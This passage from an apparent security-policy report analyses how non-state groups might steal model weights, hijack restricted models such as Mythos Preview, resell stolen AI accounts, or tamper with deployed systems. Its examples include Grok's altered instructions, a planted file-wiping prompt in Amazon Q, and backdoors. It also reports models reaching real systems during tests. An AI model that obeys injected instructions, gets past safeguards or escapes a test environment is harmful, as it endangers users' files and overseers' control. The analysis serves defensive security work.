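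These measures would take time as well as money. Mehta reports Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who was among the experts RAND consulted in 2024, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and should be required to. The experts disagreed about how much more was needed. Some thought that SL3 would stop even the most capable states, while others thought that no defence would seriously hinder them.

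A company that worried only about non-state groups could do without much of this. For example, it would have little need for SL5's protection against foreign agencies picking up the faint electronic signals that computers give off. But it might well want the SL4 limits on outgoing data and the two extra layers of security, because these would also help against a gang that AI had made more capable. It would need to complete SL3 first, since a lock on the server room is of little use if a forgotten copy of the weights is stored somewhere else. RAND similarly notes that strong protection against one type of attack does not compensate for weakness against another.

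### Running a stolen model

A thief with the weights still needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, though the computing power is not a serious obstacle. A model generally responds at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. If each chip holds 150 gigabytes, 2 terabytes of weights need 14 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. At $3 per chip per hour, the price assumed earlier for training, the 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month.

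Many criminal gangs and some terrorist groups could afford that, and it is enough to serve a small team working on one project. Anyone who wanted to send millions of fraudulent messages or attack thousands of companies at once would need more servers, and renting them would leave more records for the police to find.

The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and it is small enough that an engineer can memorize the main points. The group would also need software to run the model and somebody to get it working. This takes skill, but an engineer who has run large open-weight models could probably do it. The group would not need anyone who knew how to train a frontier model.

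In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways in which an attacker might obtain them. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across documents, messages and the minds of its staff, and can leak through a casual conversation or a conference talk. The experts consulted for the paper thought that human intelligence threats and other non-cyber routes were highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs.

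A frontier company's know-how is therefore easier to steal than its weights, but much less useful to a terrorist group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms roughly halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who stole three years of this progress could train an equivalent model with about a twentieth of the computing. That would greatly help a rival company or a state with its own data centres. A terrorist group would still have to train a model, whereas if it stole the weights it would need only two rented servers and somebody to set them up.

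## Insiders who took hacking tools and AI secrets

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, so the best evidence on how an insider might take them comes from other digital secrets. The closest parallel is government hacking tools, which spy agencies and their contractors write to break into phones and computers. These tools usually use an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Like weights, the tools are secret and dangerous, and a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place.

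AI models also differ from hacking tools in important ways. A stolen model keeps its abilities, whereas an exploit stops working on any device whose owner installs the fix. An agency also risks exposing a hacking tool each time it uses it, because the target may capture a copy, while an AI company can serve millions of customers without revealing its model's weights to any of them.

### The CIA's Vault 7 tools

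From 2012 to 2016 Joshua Schulte was a software developer in the CIA unit that builds hacking tools, and for a time he helped administer one of its servers. The unit moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he then used his administrator powers to regain control of a project. His managers noticed, warned him, and ordered that administrator powers be transferred from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly kept a session open on a server. On 20 April, after the other developers had left, he used it to copy the unit's development archives, then deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

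The CIA found out nearly eleven months later, when WikiLeaks began publishing what it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because the network kept no proper record of what its users did. Staff shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable storage devices, and most of the sensitive tools were accessible to people who didn't need them. Yet the network met every requirement the agency set at the time.

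The CIA investigators concluded that if Schulte had given the files to a hostile state, the agency might still have known nothing about it. For the same reason, the lack of known weight thefts is reassuring mainly when a company records every access to its weights.

File size may have protected the most valuable material. The finished versions of the tools were in a folder of several terabytes, which was better guarded and harder to export. The investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. This is only an inference, based partly on what WikiLeaks had not published, but it supports RAND's idea of using a model's size to slow down a thief.

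The Department of Justice says Schulte wanted revenge for the way the CIA had treated his security breaches. A jury convicted him of the theft in 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for it and for crimes involving images of child sexual abuse. The theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes a press report that the agency had to shut down some intelligence operations. By the time of the CIA's report, WikiLeaks had released mainly user guides and only limited source code, so criminals gained less than the size of the theft suggests. But the judge thought nobody would ever know the full damage, according to Fortune (2024).

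### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency. The auction attracted little money, and in April 2017 the group published many of the tools for free. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. The NotPetya attack also used it in June, causing damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

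Nobody has publicly established who took the tools or whether an insider was responsible. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, in August 2016 after finding a huge amount of classified material at his home. He received nine years in prison for keeping it, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the Shadow Brokers. A foreign intelligence service might have broken in, or an NSA hacker might have left the tools on a machine that someone else was watching. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had used versions of some of the tools months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, perhaps after capturing them when they were used in an attack.

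The thief's access and motive are therefore unknown, as is how long the theft went unnoticed. The case is much better evidence of what happens after a thief makes a dangerous tool public. A patch for EternalBlue was available before the tool's release, but the damage was still vast. No patch could disable leaked model weights, although defenders could fix some of the flaws the model might find.

### The executive who sold to a broker

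Peter Williams was a senior manager at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. In October 2025 he admitted stealing eight components of these tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the price was up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and his written contracts included further payments for technical support. He spent the money on property, jewellery, watches and holidays. He blamed his actions on depression and money troubles, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

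Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. By then Williams had been stealing for about two years. The company had just promoted him to general manager, and it had him oversee the investigation. The newsletter Zero Day reports that the investigation concluded nobody except a former employee had compromised the secure network. Williams kept stealing, and he said nothing when the company fired one of his subordinates over the leak.

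In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and a court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, according to Zero Day. He admitted costing the company $35 million. The wider harm is less clear, but MeriTalk quotes the US Treasury as saying that the broker, Operation Zero, sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it does not name.

Williams found a buyer much more easily than any known uranium thief. Smirnov, who stole uranium, planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints and hoped for $500. Williams's buyer, Operation Zero, advertises openly, and Uren (2025) notes that it claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Payments of up to $500,000 a component give an employee with debts a strong incentive to steal. No comparable broker for model weights is known, but one that already pays cryptocurrency for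 stolen code would not have to change its business much to buy them.

A broker could also sell a stolen capability to a group that has no insider and couldn't break in. Google's *Coruna* (2026) follows an iPhone hacking kit through three sets of users in 2025. A surveillance company's customer had it in February, suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians by the summer, and a criminal group operating from China was using it to steal cryptocurrency by the end of the year. Google does not know how the kit spread but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Researchers think the kit may have begun as an American government tool, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Google does not connect the kit with Williams.

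The kit does not work on the latest iPhone software, so it was losing its value to the criminals. Stolen weights would keep working for a gang that bought them third-hand, though free models would gradually catch up with the stolen one.

### An engineer's theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, worked on the systems that run AI in its data centres. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than two thousand pages over about a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a single supercomputer. During this time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

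Google noticed only the last of Ding's uploads, in December 2023, and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google discovered the earlier copying after he resigned, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it seem that he was at work while he was in China.

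In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, and each trade-secret count carries a maximum of 10. The direct harm seems limited, since his company is not known to have built anything important with the files.

The files are not known to have included model weights. Ordinary employees can usually reach documents far more easily than weights, so this doesn't show that insiders don't want weights.

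The table compares how long the thefts went unnoticed.

| Case | The thief's access | Time before the owner knew | What gave the theft away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault 7 | Developer and former server administrator | Nearly 11 months | WikiLeaks published the files |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Unknown | The group offered the tools for sale |
| Williams | Senior manager | About two years | A foreign broker had the code |
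| Ding | Engineer on AI systems | About 19 months | A late upload, then news of his company |

In the first three cases the owner learned of the theft because someone published the stolen material or offered it for sale. A terrorist group that obtained weights for its own use would have no reason to do either, so the company might learn of the theft only from an attack, if at all.

### Who can use stolen know-how

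Ding took know-how, which is of little use to a group that can't train a model but can help a company or state repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a now standard technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve the model. A rival that stole the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but it could have improved every large language model it went on to train. A state or company that expects to train many models would therefore gain more from such a theft than from stealing a single set of weights.

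Ding's files would not help a terrorist group, because they described how to link thousands of chips that the group would not have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the group could sell what it stole to somebody better equipped. That might raise money, but it would not give the group a dangerous model.

Their study also identifies an important exception. Some methods for improving a finished model are cheap and fairly simple, so a small team could apply them to a model it had downloaded. If a company had discovered a cheap way to make models much better at designing weapons, an employee could do serious harm by leaking a few pages of text. A group using the method would still need some technical skill, but not a data centre. Details of how a company's filters recognise dangerous requests could also be useful, because they might help an ordinary customer get around the filters.

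A company that worries mainly about terrorists should therefore guard these secrets as closely as its weights. It can guard the layout of its data centres less closely, unless it also worries about states and competitors.

### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan wrote for managers of nuclear sites, but they drew their lessons from many kinds of organisation. Their first lesson is that managers tend to think serious insider threats arise in other organisations. They observe that diamond mines and casinos expect employees to steal, so they take precautions. Intelligence agencies and nuclear organisations see their staff as a carefully chosen elite, and have reasons to keep telling staff how loyal they are.

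The CIA and Trenchant cases fit this lesson. The CIA unit was so intent on building cyberweapons that it neglected its own network's security. Trenchant trusted Williams enough to put him in charge of the search for the thief. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, could similarly search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. An AI company could easily make the same mistake, because it also recruits selectively and its founders may know many senior staff personally. Whoever investigates a leak should not have had access to the leaked material, which may mean bringing in someone from outside.

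Background checks would have done little to stop either man. Schulte held the highest security clearances, according to the Deccan Herald, and Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, as Uren reports. Both had presumably passed more demanding checks than most technology companies carry out. A check can reveal a criminal record or an undisclosed foreign employer, but it can't predict a quarrel at work years later. Checks also tend to concentrate on permanent staff. The group that reportedly used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model included a contractor.

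The evidence on warning signs is more mixed. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97 per cent had already worried their supervisors or colleagues. In 92 per cent of cases, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or transfer. Schulte fits this description closely. The CIA investigators say the agency failed to act on warning signs in a coordinated way, partly because its medical, personnel and security offices did not share what they knew. Ivins's employer made a similar mistake. But Schulte's managers did act on the clearest warning by removing his powers, though they failed to check that the removal had worked.

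Williams and Ding fit the description less well. Trenchant had promoted Williams, and neither man is known to have had a grievance. A company that watches only for angry employees might catch someone like Schulte but miss someone quietly planning to get rich. Improving morale has the same limitation, although Bunn and Sagan are right to recommend it. Setting up fair complaint procedures and dealing with bullying managers cost very little, and would be worthwhile even if they never prevented a theft.

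Security staff need watching too. Bunn and Sagan cite a 1990 RAND study in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This is a share of thefts, not a rate per worker, so it doesn't show that guards are more dishonest than other workers. They may have been a large part of the workforce and had keys and quiet night shifts. The figure is also old and describes the theft of physical goods.

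It still warns against assuming that extra guards always make a place safer. In an AI company, the nearest equivalents to guards are the administrators who can grant access, change logs and switch off alarms. Schulte had been an administrator, and he used the powers he had kept to hide the theft. A company that adds administrators to protect its model weights also adds people who could steal them, unless each one needs a colleague's approval for sensitive actions.

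Insiders who work together are harder to stop. They committed about 10 per cent of the crimes in the same RAND data. Ding's colleague with the badge may not have known about any theft, but the favour shows how easily a friend can defeat a control that depends on everyone following the rules.

These lessons can mislead because they come from failures. A study of saboteurs can show how many had quarrelled with their managers, but not how many other employees quarrel with theirs and never sabotage anything.

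### What tighter control costs

Suppose one person in a company of 5,000 is planning a theft. If 97 per cent of thieves behave in a worrying way beforehand, a watchful company will probably notice this one. But if 5 per cent of honest employees also behave that way at some point, the company will notice about 250 of them too, and each suspect will have less than a half per cent chance of being the thief. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but even at 1 per cent there would be about 50 innocent suspects. Warning signs can therefore justify a conversation or a closer look at someone's access, but they rarely justify an accusation.

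The mistaken accusation at Trenchant harmed the employee who was fired, and investigators stopped looking for the real thief. Bunn and Sagan also describe the case of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Prosecutors charged him with stealing weapon designs for China but never proved it, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. Lee said he had taken classified files home as a backup. Many AI researchers come from China, and a company that treated nationality as a warning sign would wrong many of them and drive away people it needs. Nationality would also have given investigators no reason to look at Schulte or Williams.

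Slower research is probably the biggest drawback of guarding against insiders. As the main protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the secrets they need for their own work. At the third of their five security levels, meant to stop insiders and crime syndicates, a company would ban personal devices from AI research, restrict copying and screen captures, and use software to look for unusual behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to start hindering daily work. At the fourth level, employees would have to report certain relationships, take holidays so that a colleague could notice anything odd, and accept strict limits on foreign travel.

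The study's experts disagreed sharply about these measures. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and the burden would be heavy, but they differed mainly over whether the secrets were worth that burden. For a company concerned only with terrorists, most know-how is not worth protecting this way. The company could strictly control the weights and a short list of dangerous methods, and leave the rest of its research fairly open. This would not have stopped Ding from taking secrets, but the ones he took would not have been useful to a terrorist.

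Compartmentalisation can also make it harder to notice a dangerous employee. Bunn and Sagan describe how the US Army and the FBI each had alarming information about Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, but did not share it properly, so nobody put it together before he shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. A company should therefore divide up its technical secrets but make sure that at least one small team sees all the security concerns about each person.

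Burdensome rules may not even work. Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's guess that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. The reasoning behind the guess is sound. Employees ignore rules that seem senseless, and then become careless about the important ones. Removing a useless rule may therefore improve security with no downside.

The last drawback affects employees who want to warn the public. An engineer who thinks a company is hiding a dangerous test result may need to copy documents to prove it, and monitoring software can't distinguish this from theft. Staff may also keep quiet if they fear punishment. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing employees could have lost their vested shares for criticising the company. RCFP, an American press-freedom group, notes that Schulte's sentence was the longest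 yet for disclosing defence information outside traditional spying cases. His other crimes and his wish for revenge make him a poor example of a whistleblower, but a sentence of that length might still frighten someone with better motives.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at the second of their five levels, alongside ordinary measures such as encryption. This makes sense for security as well as fairness, because employees are often the first to notice shared passwords or an administrator with too much power. Staff need a safe way to show evidence to the board or a regulator without removing it from the company's systems. If they had one, someone who instead copied the weights to a private device would be much harder to mistake for a whistleblower.

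## The Claude Mythos case: unauthorised use of a restricted model

An insider who can't copy a model's weights may still be able to give other people access to the model. This seems to have happened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept off general sale because it was so good at hacking. A small online group reportedly began using it on the day Anthropic announced it. Nobody has suggested that the group took the weights, so this was hijacking. It is the clearest known case of a non-state group gaining unauthorised use of a model that its developer had restricted as dangerous.

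### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April alongside Project Glasswing, a scheme that gave selected organisations early access. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), in tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits for these flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight, and by morning they had working exploits.

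Project Glasswing had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and around 40 other organisations also received access. They were supposed to repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

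Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, called the publicity "fear-based marketing", though he had a commercial reason to play down a competitor's product. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which does not sell models, support Anthropic. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on several attempts. The task would typically take human professionals days, so a model that can do it is a serious help to an attacker.

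### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg reported the news on 21 April in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on an unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Slashdot, a technology discussion site, reproduced several paragraphs of the article under the same headline. Those paragraphs show that the unnamed person was the contractor whose access the group had used.

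Anthropic's replies were much narrower. In AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), the company said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment (computer systems set aside for outside companies that help develop its models). CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had detected nothing beyond that environment.

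| Question | Bloomberg's account | Anthropic's public position in April |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the model? | A handful of people in a private online group that hunts for unreleased models | No comment on who they were |
| How did they reach it? | With a contractor's access and an educated guess about where the model was | It was investigating a report of access through a supplier |
| When did they use it? | From 7 April, and still at the time of publication | No dates given |
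| What did they do with it? | Simple tasks such as building websites, and no hacking | No comment on their requests |
| Did they reach anything else? | Yes, other unreleased Anthropic models | No sign of any effect on its own systems |

The live demonstration leaves little doubt that the group could use the model. The claim that the group did nothing harmful has much less support. It comes from the contractor, who had as much reason to seem harmless as Smirnov did when he described his uranium thefts. Anthropic could presumably check the claim against its records.

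Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its long post from the end of August about its security work, does not mention the case. The supplier's name and the date the group lost access, if it did, are still not public. It is also unclear whether anyone else used the same route. Techopedia noted at the time that Anthropic had not said whether any data was removed.

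### What the group had and what it lacked

For about two weeks, the group had access to a model that Anthropic would not sell to the public. The group needed no training budget or chips, and as far as anyone knows it paid nothing, although somebody else must have paid for the computing.

The group did not have the weights, so it could not retrain the model, keep a copy or post one online, and it could not stop Anthropic from recording its requests. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) cites Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, as saying that the company was able to "log and track model use". Bloomberg's source said the group chose harmless tasks partly to avoid detection. If this is true, monitoring limited what the group did even though nobody at Anthropic had noticed the unauthorised use. A thief with a private copy of the model would not have had this reason to avoid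 harmful tasks.

Still, it was a reporter who uncovered the access. If Anthropic had a 20 per cent chance each day of noticing an intruder, the intruder would have only a 4 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 14 days. At 2 per cent a day, that chance would rise to 75 per cent. The two weeks therefore suggest that Anthropic was unlikely to notice harmless-looking use, which is not surprising when the access belonged to someone whose job was to try out models. They are weak evidence of how quickly it would have noticed someone writing exploits.

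An attacker might not have needed two weeks. If the model could produce a working exploit overnight, a hijacker could have saved it and still used it after losing access the next day. After a hijacking, unlike a theft of weights, the developer has records of how the intruder used the model. Anthropic could use them to look up which flaws the intruder had found and warn the companies responsible for the software. No similar repair is possible if the intruder has saved instructions for a weapon.

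Anthropic's August post says that organisations testing its models for hacking ability, and some early partners, use versions with reduced safeguards. This is sensible because testers can't measure an ability that safeguards block. But it means that a tester's login, if borrowed, could be more dangerous than an ordinary customer's. It is not publicly known whether the group used a version of Mythos Preview with reduced safeguards.

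### Suppliers and contractors as a weak point

RAND's security levels are a poor guide to this kind of failure because they concern the security of model weights. A company could secure its weights perfectly and still not know who was using its model at a supplier.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the chosen companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Some invented numbers show why he might be right. If 50 organisations each gave access to 50 people, and each person had a one in a thousand chance of misusing or losing that access in a given month, the chance of at least one lapse that month would be 1 − 0.999^2,500, or about 92 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent for 100 people. The contractor in this case evaluated models and was not described as working for a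 Glasswing partner, so a full count would also have to include suppliers' staff.

The case shows that getting in was easy, and a state would certainly have been interested, but it is not evidence that a state got in. Lindner's other conclusion, that if a random online group could get in, China already had, therefore goes too far.

The critics disagreed about how much blame Anthropic deserved. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that no company is completely secure and that people are often the weakest link, though she also called the episode a humiliation. Olejnik was less forgiving, calling it an "entirely imaginable" failure of a kind the industry had dealt with for 20 years. The group had based its guess partly on information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers. Hart points out that the breach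 was public before the release of Mythos, so Anthropic had time to prepare.

Olejnik's argument is stronger because the remedy was ordinary. The contractor had permission to use some Anthropic models for evaluation work, and a Slashdot commenter asked why each model had not required separate permission. If the commenter has understood the arrangement correctly, a list of named people allowed to use Mythos might have been enough to keep the group out. The Next Web blames the supplier's security as much as Anthropic's own controls. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, also describes the group's techniques as ordinary and recommends closer scrutiny of AI suppliers.

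Outside organisations have caused security problems for AI companies before and since. Mistral blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of a customer, and Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, because somebody had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to normally run the tests without internet access, to keep the model's credentials outside the test environment, and to have a monitor watch each test as it runs and stop it if necessary.

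These rules are mainly meant to stop a model from escaping a test. They would do less to stop a tester from letting friends in, although live monitoring might catch some cases. In August Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for partners using Mythos 5, a later model in the same line that also runs without hacking safeguards. Anyone who borrowed one of those partners' accounts would therefore have obtained a more capable model with fewer restrictions.

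The company began a broader security effort in early April, before Bloomberg's story. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. These changes should make theft harder, but they would not necessarily have kept the group out, because the group never needed the weights.

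### Stolen and resold access

Most criminals who use someone else's access to a model probably want one less exclusive than Mythos. Ordinary customers of AI services lose their passwords and access keys just as people lose any other password.

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it publicly named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected login details that customers had left exposed online and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. It then altered what the services would do and sold the access, with instructions for making prohibited images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation.

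These were a company's allegations in a civil case, and the images are far less dangerous than a weapon of mass harm. But the case shows a division of labour that could serve other purposes. The buyers did not have to find a victim or get past any safeguards because they paid someone who had already done so, much as a gang can buy a hacking tool from a broker. The original customer got the bill, and the provider's records led first to that customer rather than to the person typing.

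This weakens the argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that identity checks let a provider block anyone who keeps trying to get around its safeguards. If an account has been stolen, even a thorough check identifies the customer rather than the thief. The provider has to notice a change in how the account is used, which is harder when the thief's requests resemble the customer's.

The trade seems to have grown since. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop reported that the attackers were pairing automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency thought the attacks were quicker, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and it believed that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. Attackers who can use either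 source have little need to break into a frontier developer.

### Criminals with ordinary accounts

Other criminals don't need to hijack anything, because they simply open accounts of their own.

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code helped find weak targets and break into their networks. It also went through the stolen financial records to work out how much to ask for, and drafted the demands.

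The agent did work that would normally have needed several skilled people, and it did so on a monitored commercial service. Anthropic discovered the operation too late to protect the 17 organisations, but it then banned the accounts and developed new ways to detect similar operations.

Safeguards have improved since then, but unevenly. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* that finding a reliable way past the safeguards cost about $58 for the least secure of four leading models. The two most secure models withstood every attempt in the same tests.

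### Whether access matters more than theft

Most criminals are better off using a model through an account than stealing a copy. They can open an account with an email address and a credit card, possibly someone else's, whereas a stolen model requires people to steal it and set it up and, on the figures used earlier, about $35,000 a month in rented servers. An extortionist needs the model only until the victims pay, so a permanent copy has little extra value. If the provider closes the account, the criminal can open or buy another.

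Criminals have misused accounts but are not known to have stolen frontier weights. This may partly be because account misuse is easier to detect than theft, but we would still expect misuse to be more common because it costs less and takes less effort.

A developer that can monitor and withdraw access to a model can limit its most dangerous uses, even if this does little about common crime. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may have to ask about it for months, on subjects that the developer's filters are designed to recognise. If the developer had a 2 per cent chance of noticing each day, a 90-day project would have only about a 16 per cent chance of escaping notice, while an overnight search for a software flaw would have a 98 per cent chance of doing so. Monitoring therefore protects better against a long weapons project than against a quick theft, and the weapons project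 could kill many more people.

The sum assumes that being noticed once ends the project. It might not if the group spread its questions over several stolen accounts or moved to a provider with weaker safeguards. The sum also assumes that somebody is watching every account, and some business customers don't want their provider to keep their conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced in September to combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. An automated check can flag a request as it arrives, but if a company has kept nothing, its investigators can't later see what an intruder learned.

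It is hard to judge from these cases how well monitoring works overall. Microsoft and Anthropic could describe Storm-2139 and the extortionist because they caught them, but neither company can count the customers it missed. The Mythos group became known only because one of its members talked to a journalist. A criminal group would have had no reason to do that, and a competent one might also have saved its more revealing requests for the last night.

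Even imperfect monitoring gives a group planning mass harm a reason to want a model it can run without being watched, but it may be able to download one rather than steal it. Stealing weights therefore makes sense only for the fairly small set of people who need an ability unique to guarded models, can't get it in a few sessions on a borrowed account, and can't wait for somebody to publish a model that has it.

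## Tampering with AI systems that others run

An attacker who can't obtain a dangerous model may still be able to do harm by subverting one that other people use. A popular chatbot would give the attacker an audience of millions, and a programming assistant would often let them read, change and delete files on its users' computers. Users have already given this access to a product they trust, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each computer separately.

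An attacker can most easily change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. An attacker can also alter the software that connects the model to files, websites and other programs. Corrupted training is harder to detect. Planted material teaches the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A developer can quickly restore an old system prompt or old software, but a backdoor is part of the model's weights, so removing it may mean retraining the model.

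### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of Musk's social network, X. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone and who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

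A change to Grok at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May was far more conspicuous. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. xAI said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for such changes but admitted that somebody had got round it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The employee only needed to be able to edit one piece of text, which could affect any reply Grok gave on X.

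Users noticed almost at once. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of the replies. xAI took nearly two days to explain what had happened. The known harm was limited to unsolicited, inflammatory political claims and some damage to Grok's reputation.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day with a photograph from a dog show, thought the instruction took effect much more often than intended because whoever wrote it had made a mistake. If so, that mistake exposed the change. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer, because readers would have struggled to tell it from ordinary bias.

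Neither change is known to have involved an outside group, and the evidence that rogue employees were responsible comes from xAI itself. Grok's replies in May echoed claims that Musk had often made. The investor Paul Graham wrote that it would be "really bad" if the people who control widely used AI systems were editing the systems' opinions. Authorised instructions can also cause trouble. In July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after further changes to its instructions, which xAI is not known to have blamed on a rogue employee. xAI removed the directive, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

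### The wiping instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a programming assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. One version is an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The extension's source code is public, and anyone can propose changes to it. In July 2025 an outsider obtained a credential that Amazon's automated systems used to manage the code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that Amazon had not properly limited what the credential allowed. The outsider used the credential to add code to the project, and the next release automatically included it.

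The added text was an instruction for the assistant to delete its user's files and cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* dates the change to 13 July, ten days before AWS published its bulletin. According to the OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), the release exposed nearly a million users, though it is unclear how many installed it.

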